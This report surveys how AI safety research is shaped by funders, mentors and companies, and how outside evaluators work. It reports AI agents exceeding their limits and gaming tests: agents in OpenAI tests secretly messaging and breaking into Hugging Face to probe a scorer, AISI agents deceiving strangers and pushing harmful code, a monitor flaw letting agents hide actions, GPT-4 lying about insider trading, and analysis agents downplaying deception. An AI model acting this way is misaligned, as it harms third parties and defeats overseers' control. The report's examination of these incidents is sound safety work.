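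Four of the 17 interviewees described mentors or institutions that discouraged or undervalued this kind of work. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects. Another, whose adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores and reaching artificial general intelligence, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. All four were among the seven students interviewed. But people who volunteered for an interview were probably keener on human research than most, so they had more reason to clash with their supervisors.

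These cases show mentors discouraging a method. That they also determine what the whole field studies is an inference, but the way a fellowship programme allocates places makes it plausible. If 30 of the 100 or so mentors at MATS work on one topic, they will take about 36 of its 120 fellows, whether half of the applicants wanted that topic or only a tenth did. If those fellows stay with the topic and later become mentors, it could keep its share of the field for years after applicants' interests have changed. Comparing what fellows proposed in their applications with what they later published would show whether this happens.

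### Funders

A lack of money rules out some projects directly. One of Bo's interviewees had a complete proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. The study would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another interviewee said a computational study costs less than $1,000 per paper, presumably without salaries. On those figures, a funder could pay for one study of people or 300 computational papers. A funder who judged success by the number of papers would favour computational work even with no preference about topic.

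Bo and colleagues suspect that the wording of grant programmes also affects which topics researchers choose. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project were both aimed mainly at technical work on alignment, which may have discouraged people from proposing anything else. Although the programmes' wording is on record, this effect is hard to confirm because there is no record of proposals that people decided not to write. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen some movement towards including social research.

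Much of the funding for AI safety research comes from a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. According to Transformer, these donors pay for many of the programmes that train safety researchers, including MATS and ARENA. METR's staff include former employees of Coefficient Giving and other organisations connected to the movement. These ties are well documented, but they don't show that donors rejected good proposals from outsiders. Public funding records list only successful applications, so a researcher would also need the rejected ones to see how funders chose between proposals.

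Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how money and ideas circulate in this community. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in a 2024 special issue of the journal First Monday. They treated the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They mainly conclude that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. The paper opens with an invented student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and then realises that one community has influenced most of these decisions.

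Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe this community in detail and deliberately left out parallel ones, such as AI ethics. Without a comparison, their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, most of which also have favourite journals, funders and career paths. An event in their account could be used to test whether funders strongly influence the choice of topics. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through the FTX Future Fund, which closed within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. If funders do have that influence, researchers who lost their grants should have changed topics more often than similar researchers with other funding.

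### Company reviewers

The former OpenAI employee who described the company's publication review to Transformer said the review also affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers who expected a paper to be blocked wondered why they should spend time on it. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. This testimony comes from one or two people and concerns one company. It is reasonable to infer that published company research gives too favorable a picture, but outsiders cannot count the projects that staff never began.

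Companies also have better reasons for keeping research private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that attackers may use a paper on defences to get around them, and that some safety methods would also help a competitor or a foreign government build more capable systems. Some results stay unpublished because nobody wants to write the paper.

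Companies may also influence academic publishing. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue in their introduction to the First Monday issue that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what mainstream computer science publications can say (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) offers some evidence on company influence across AI research in general, from a sample of about 9,250 papers with published code. Most came from purely academic teams, whose work still differed clearly from that of teams with company authors. Mixed teams of academics and company staff asked questions closer to industry's and had more success with both their papers and their code. The overlap with industry's questions may arise because academics change their questions to suit company partners, or because companies choose partners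 who already share their interests.

### Job prospects

Students have an obvious reason to choose topics that employers want, particularly since most people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, but it is harder to show that they do. In Bo's survey, respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected their research on human subjects, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, but the effect on their careers averaged only 0.9 and the effect on publication 1.0.

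Career worries can still matter a great deal to individuals. One student in a highly theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would stop seeing her as a theorist and assume she was "doing 'woman' research". The survey averages may also understate these worries, since the respondents already worked in the field, and anyone who had switched to a safer subject to get a job was unlikely to be at the conference.

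### Topics that companies leave alone

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers that one of the companies had published or whose first author worked at one. They assigned each paper to a single topic and considered whether research on that topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

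| Topic | Papers | Forecast made in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Stays large |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Stays large |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Stays large |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays large |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | Some growth |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Some growth |
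| Safety by design, including agent foundations and guaranteed safe AI | 2 | Stays small |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Stays small |
| Control of models that may be working against their users | 0 | Some growth |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Stays small |

The most popular topic, human feedback, is also the one that most clearly makes a chatbot more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little reason to fund three of the others. Deliberately building a model that misbehaves could alarm the public, encourage new regulation and, if a similar fault later caused harm, help a court find that the company had known about the danger. When several companies' systems interact badly, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no single company gains much from preventing the problem. Safety by design would take years and might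 at first produce less capable systems. Delaney and colleagues suggested these topics might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported them.

The reviewers documented the counts but inferred the incentives. They chose to ignore the values of the companies' staff, and noted that Anthropic had pioneered the study of deliberately misbehaving models even though this appeared to go against its interests. Their search terms also missed some relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests DeepMind had published for cooperation between AI systems.

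Two of the forecasts already look doubtful. OpenAI's 2025 research on emergent misalignment falls under the study of models deliberately built to misbehave, a category that was expected to stay small. Later that year, Google DeepMind cut back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, despite the forecast that this would remain a large area. Two examples can't show how company research has changed overall. Measuring that would require a new count of the papers published since July 2024.

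### The case of interpretability

People have argued more about the popularity of mechanistic interpretability than about that of any other safety topic. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts, the field began with attempts to understand image-processing networks. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, had their own ways of looking inside language models, and for some time they knew little about the other group. When the mechanistic researchers began to engage with academia, many language researchers complained that they were rediscovering methods others had already invented and refined.

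Mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of how a network computes its answers gave more insight than the older methods. Both sides could be right, since a group can add something new and still repeat earlier work that it has not read.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it in interpretability research. In the strictest sense, a researcher has to show that some part of the model causes the behaviour. OpenAI's experiment on the toxic persona feature meets this standard, because strengthening the feature made the model misbehave. In a looser sense, any study of a model's internals counts. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers or, most broadly, to all interpretability research. ARC uses it in yet another sense, to describe its estimation methods.

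Language researchers increasingly accept the broadest use of "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe joke about the reasons in a passage quoted by Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Saphra belongs to the older community, so this is an insider's account of how student demand and grants can change what academics call their work. It is weaker evidence that student demand and grants changed the work itself. A professor who had studied language models' internals for years could adopt the new label without changing their research, and the number of mechanistic interpretability papers would still go up.

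Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. Anthropic led company research on the subject. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 of 17 company papers, although they count 19 elsewhere in the same review, so its share was between 63% and 71%. They suggest that this lead may reflect Anthropic's own values and history.

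Mechanistic interpretability would probably have appealed to academics without any encouragement from Anthropic. Researchers can do it on small open models, and it readily produces papers. It is also less risky for companies to publish than details of their defences, so it probably makes up a larger share of the safety research they publish than of all the safety research they do. Hendrycks may be right about the influence of Anthropic and its allies, but the topic's popularity doesn't prove it.

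Whether the interest is misguided depends on what the research can achieve. Its supporters hope to find out what a model is trying to do, including whether it is deceiving people, without relying on its answers. In a 2024 study that Delaney and colleagues describe, Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code in a medium-sized language model, and changed the model's behaviour by adjusting such features. They said this showed only that the approach might plausibly be useful for safety. OpenAI's work on the toxic persona and the Bonn group's 2026 tests on open-weight models have strengthened the case, but neither shows that a company has relied on the method to decide whether to release a model.

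Transformer reported Google DeepMind's late-2025 retreat as partial. The retreat was a warning to anyone who had chosen the topic hoping for a job there, but it was only one company's decision. Interpretability was still the largest topic in the conference tracker's count of safety papers to mid-2026. That count can't yet show how academics responded, because many of those papers must have been under way before DeepMind's announcement.

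### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Among the 4,564 authors in their dataset with at least two relevant papers, they linked any two who had written one together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, significantly more than in randomised networks. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

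Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own group and ethics authors had 68.2%, so the separation is real but weaker than the overall figure of 83.1% implies. That figure is higher than both, so it can't be their average and must treat authors who work on both subjects differently. These authors made up 51% of the sample, partly because a single keyword from the other field was enough to put someone in the mixed category.

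Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics research depends on very few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the group labels. A few prolific authors connect almost everyone in a network like this, whatever the groups are, so the 88.1% figure is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

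Neither result measures how isolated the dedicated safety community is from the rest of academia. Most conference papers on safety now come from people with no known link to that community. Critics who call the field insular mainly mean the smaller group around the nonprofits, fellowship programmes and forums. Transformer reports that members of this group in the San Francisco Bay Area and London often work in the same buildings, share houses and date one another. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum have to win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, even if they already have a job in alignment.

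David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave him three main reasons for not publishing at ordinary conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. Krueger also wrote that claims on LessWrong had led some established academics to think its users were very confident and knew very little.

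### Scheming and the ape-language studies

A 2025 paper, which Transformer quotes at length, argues that this closeness may have distorted research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. The paper compares that research with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when researchers who badly wanted the apes to succeed read too much into what the animals did. It notes that most of the papers on scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of researchers who belong to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They might be more likely than others to interpret an odd answer to an odd prompt as a sign of a rogue machine.

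In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in a simulated job as a stock trader and told it to make money within the law. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and then gave its manager a false explanation. In its written reasoning, it had concluded that it should not reveal the tip. The researchers recorded exactly what the model wrote, so there is little doubt about its behaviour. Concluding that the model had a lasting tendency to deceive, rather than that it was playing the part the scenario suggested, requires a further inference. A community that expects deception may make that inference too easily.

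The overlap between authors is easy to check, but the bias is inferred from it. People who share an expectation can still be right, and those who first take a risk seriously are often the first to look for evidence of it. Sigal Samuel explained in Vox that the researchers who wrote the paper wanted more careful claims because they took the risks seriously. The paper judged experiments on the models of its time, so it can't establish what later models do.

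Members of the community give two main defences of the way they work. One is that safety researchers have to act before the evidence is complete. A technical researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed described them as trying to get ahead of harms that seem very likely but haven't yet appeared. If they waited for proof that would satisfy every sceptic, a disaster might happen first and provide it. This is a good reason to investigate scheming early and to publish suggestive results, but it doesn't make any particular interpretation of those results more likely.

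The other defence is that trust saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that he could message people he already knew, while he had to vet a stranger from the internet. The time saved matters to a small group with little money. But hiring this way also favours applicants with connections, who are likely to have learned the same ideas from the same mentors.

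Insularity can waste time too. A trainee who spends a three-month fellowship rebuilding a method that language researchers published years ago would have done better to spend the first week reading their papers. Outside checks can also be quick. OpenAI published its check of emergent misalignment within six months of the discovery. Researchers who doubt a claim about scheming can often run a similar check by paying to send the same prompts to the same model, if the original team publishes the prompts and the company hasn't withdrawn the model.

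## Technical work in companies, nonprofits and public institutes

Company staff can change how their next model is trained and read the records of models the company never released. University groups can do neither, but they can repeat experiments on any model they can access. Nonprofits and government institutes can do some of the company's work when it gives them access, and organisations that use AI can monitor their own systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) went far beyond their instructions in tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute. The responses to these incidents give a fair idea of how quickly each kind of organisation can work.

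### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had relaxed some safeguards to measure their full ability and set up the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

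| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An OpenAI agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | Tests have resumed, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
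| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By these dates, the company's alarm went off 68 days after the first message. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant that activity was. After they had the damaged system rebuilt, testing resumed and the agents soon found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

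Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation, which was fast by academic standards. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out four weeks after OpenAI agreed to give them access and 46 days after the attack began. Peer review alone takes about twice as long at the fastest conferences. An academic group could have posted a preprint as quickly, but it would not have had the records.

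The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of that selection, and OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say the later visits led them to expand and revise the report substantially. They also had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI's own researchers could not access either. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

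OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period investigated as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' own report gives the formal start as 26 June, though nearly all their transcripts were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the training incidents in May and June, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's network and the quality of the company's response. The public has only OpenAI's account of most of the period in which the company missed the warnings.

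Even so, the investigation improved the explanation of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) had written that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the scoring worked, because they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. If that is right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

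### Companies

Only OpenAI could trace the behaviour to training. When it reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during the run and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. OpenAI thinks this began with training on tasks where agents were allowed to work together, and spread to tasks where they were not.

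OpenAI also found a simpler cause: agents with no legitimate way to succeed had rarely given up. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer could reduce this pressure by removing broken tasks or by training agents to report that they are stuck.

OpenAI restricted access to the main model, delayed its most advanced training runs, tightened the isolation of its test systems and used more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning. No outsider could have made these changes. But the company had adjusted its monitor to find kinds of behaviour it already knew about from the incident, so the monitor's success at finding them in old records is weak evidence that it would catch something new.

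Companies are also poor judges of their own safety. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found answers to such surveys unreliable. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct, but someone who read only the company's report would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

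### Nonprofits

METR's review came out 10 to 14 weeks after Anthropic's report, so nonprofits are not always faster than a conference. Nonprofits work fastest when they are already inside the company. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

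OpenAI received a 61-page report long before the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI took up the findings before they were published, whereas academic research is usually published first. This arrangement is good for fixing a fault quickly, but it does little for researchers at other companies that may have the same fault.

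A nonprofit can also choose between a fast investigation and a thorough one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigating such incidents. A full investigation would examine whether a particular training run caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the company's remedy would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations first to establish the basic facts. The Hugging Face report was one of these narrower investigations. OpenAI itself answered the question about training, and nobody independent checked its answer.

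### Public institutes

Companies let the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models with some safety filters switched off, which they rarely allow academic groups to do. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It left the agents connected to the internet to measure what they could do under realistic conditions.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. These included attempts to deceive strangers and to get harmful code into public software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in about 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These are not reliable rates for either model, because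 most of the actions came from one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that it had left behind.

AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because people outside the institute were careful. For example, a volunteer maintainer of one of the public projects refused to approve the harmful code.

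The report acknowledges that AISI had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch a test while it ran. Some instructions also led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed. Near-impossible tasks had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI too. AISI, a government body, planned to ask METR, a nonprofit, to review the incident.

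AISI gets access to new models through voluntary agreements with the companies, as Shepparton News reports. Although it tests for a government, it has no power to demand a model. Its advantages over a university are security, trust and staff who do this work full-time.

### Organisations that use AI

Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separates real threats from routine noise in the company's security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

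Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Running it there also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company. METR had a similar problem during its investigation until OpenAI turned off the relevant filters. An ordinary company under attack might have neither a suitable open-weight model ready to run nor an AI developer willing to make an exception.

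An organisation knows what normal activity on its own systems looks like, so local monitoring can detect harm that neither the developer nor a tester anticipated, but it cannot explain that harm. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it and had no way to find out how the agents had learned to behave that way.

### Research by AI agents

The investigators also needed AI to keep up. A million-token transcript contains about 750,000 words and takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, and many were several times as long. The three investigators had six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

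Wijk and colleagues say that the investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI, but that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and so made deceptive behaviour sound more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

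AI companies also hope to automate some safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers on ten target failures, with 28 human researchers for comparison. A list of known failures gives an agent a definite target, which open-ended research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

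Two rejections are too few to establish a rate, since they would happen a quarter of the time even if authors accepted half of such results. The finding is more useful for what it suggests about the division of labour, because engineering was not what held the agents back. It also fits the Hugging Face investigation, where agents read far more than people could but often missed what mattered.

If agents speed up the engineering and reading, only people who can pay for agents and judge their work will be able to keep pace. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in its six days on site. Few university groups could spend that much in a week, but many have experienced researchers who can tell a good result from a bad one.

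### Dependence on the companies

The quality of outside work depends heavily on terms that the companies set. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the basic terms of the engagement, from the Hugging Face report. METR and Redwood could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and they reported that it had not. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, still thought the terms far too restrictive. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and a law to compel companies to cooperate if necessary.

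Fear of losing access can also affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. However, they took no payment, and a group that depended on the company for income would probably feel more pressure.

This work has no settled funding model. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of an October CNBC report, quotes the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the problem is partly who will pay the evaluators. METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free credits. Anthropic, by contrast, will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's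 *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

Staff also move between evaluators and companies. Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI employee until October, had earlier worked with Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn on the insider-trading experiment with GPT-4, and Apollo is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Such ties might make evaluators reluctant to embarrass former colleagues, but they also help evaluators know what to ask for. In October OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and one of the others, Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI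 disputes. Whatever the reason, Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which would make any outside evaluation worse.

### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluation.

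Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for the removal of only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

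OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment of monitoring still under discussion |
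| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The use of model internals to monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

These projects are much larger than the Hugging Face investigation. Six people working for four months is about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators who spent six days on site. METR's assessment will also examine how misaligned behaviour appears during training, which is part of what the Hugging Face investigation left out.

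In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the assessors' access is still well short of an employee's. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The three dismissed employees all say that this structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so the terms may improve.

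Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement is enough. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier company. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. In his experience, auditors find real problems only in the areas they have time to reach.

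Sampling partly solves this problem. By the earlier calculation for rare model failures, a random sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of records. Six people could examine that many with the help of AI, but the evaluators would have to draw the sample themselves and recognise the problem when they saw it. The first 285 transcripts that OpenAI gave to METR and Redwood were close to that number, but they were not a random sample. Sampling also cannot reveal a decision that left no record, so it matters whom evaluators may talk to.

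All of this depends on the companies' continued goodwill. The audit laws in Illinois and California are the other remedy under way, and a legal duty would remain even if a company changed its mind. How much an audit law can achieve depends on what the auditor may see, who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the findings become public.

### Whether safety work speeds deployment

Some critics think that technical safety staff in AI companies do more harm than good. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post online by August 2024, Remmelt Ellen argued that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn those models into products. Ellen also argued that visible safety work attracts idealistic recruits and reassures politicians and customers. Competition can also push a company to reassign its safety staff to other work.

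A representative of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, disagreed in the replies, saying that joining such a company could be the best step for some people. Another reader argued that the company would fill the post anyway, probably with someone less concerned about safety. The reader added that a group's beliefs tend to converge over time, so a few worried employees can make the whole company more cautious. Ellen answered that people should not look at each job in isolation. If careers organisations and safety researchers withdrew together, the public would learn that they no longer trusted the companies.

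The disagreement depends largely on what a company would do without the safety work. Better safeguards reduce the harm if it would release a model anyway, but they bring the release forward if it would otherwise wait until the model was safe enough. The second case does happen, since OpenAI delayed some training runs after the Hugging Face incident while it improved its safeguards. Work that brings a release forward can still be worthwhile if the safeguards are good, but it is dangerous if they only look good, which is another reason to have outsiders test them.

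### Dividing the work

One proposal divides safety work partly by who can act on the results. It holds that company staff should do most of the work of making their own systems safe, because they know which safeguards are already in use, have unpublished data and can put a fix into the product. By one guess, a researcher who wants to reduce the risks from a well-run company's own models is 3 to 100 times as productive inside the company as outside. Under the proposal, outsiders should concentrate on work where a company's own claims are not enough, such as measuring dangerous capabilities, which a company might understate to avoid regulation or exaggerate to attract attention.

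If a company has only ten to thirty staff who care about safety, they would spend all their time putting safeguards in place and have none left to invent new ones. Outside researchers could develop and test methods on open-weight models, then hand them over to the company. Companies often hesitate to share their research with competitors, but outside researchers can share a method with all of them.

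Some members of the safety community argue that outsiders now do more valuable work than any one company. A rough estimate puts the output of the 500 best outsiders at twice that of the leading company, falling to half in the last months before AI systems take over most of the research. These numbers are little more than intuition, and the comparison favours outsiders because it sets them as a group against a single company. If two competitors each did as much as the leader, outsiders would do 40% of the total now and about 14% later. Even the smaller share would be a large contribution, particularly if it included most of the independent checks.

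The estimate also assumes that outsiders will fall behind mainly because companies have better models and more computing power. Companies could narrow that gap by giving outsiders more access to both, as OpenAI did when it increased METR's rate limit (the amount of text its agents could process per minute) tenfold during the investigation. More outsiders might also join companies, but that takes time. If AI progress were fast, many would still be outside when their help mattered most.

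Both versions focus on the companies that build models. A third approach would put safety staff in every organisation that relies on AI, because many failures depend on how an organisation uses a model and what it connects the model to. US regulators set a precedent in 2011, after the financial crisis, when they told banks to manage the risks of their quantitative models, including those built by other firms, and to have independent staff challenge them. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first could similarly check whether the AI treats some groups worse, which the developer could not do without the hospital's records.

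This would require many more people than the field has, but most would not need to be researchers. A hospital needs someone who can test a system, watch its results and switch it off. The hospital would still need the developer to correct a fault in the model, and someone outside both organisations to find out whether other hospitals had the same fault.
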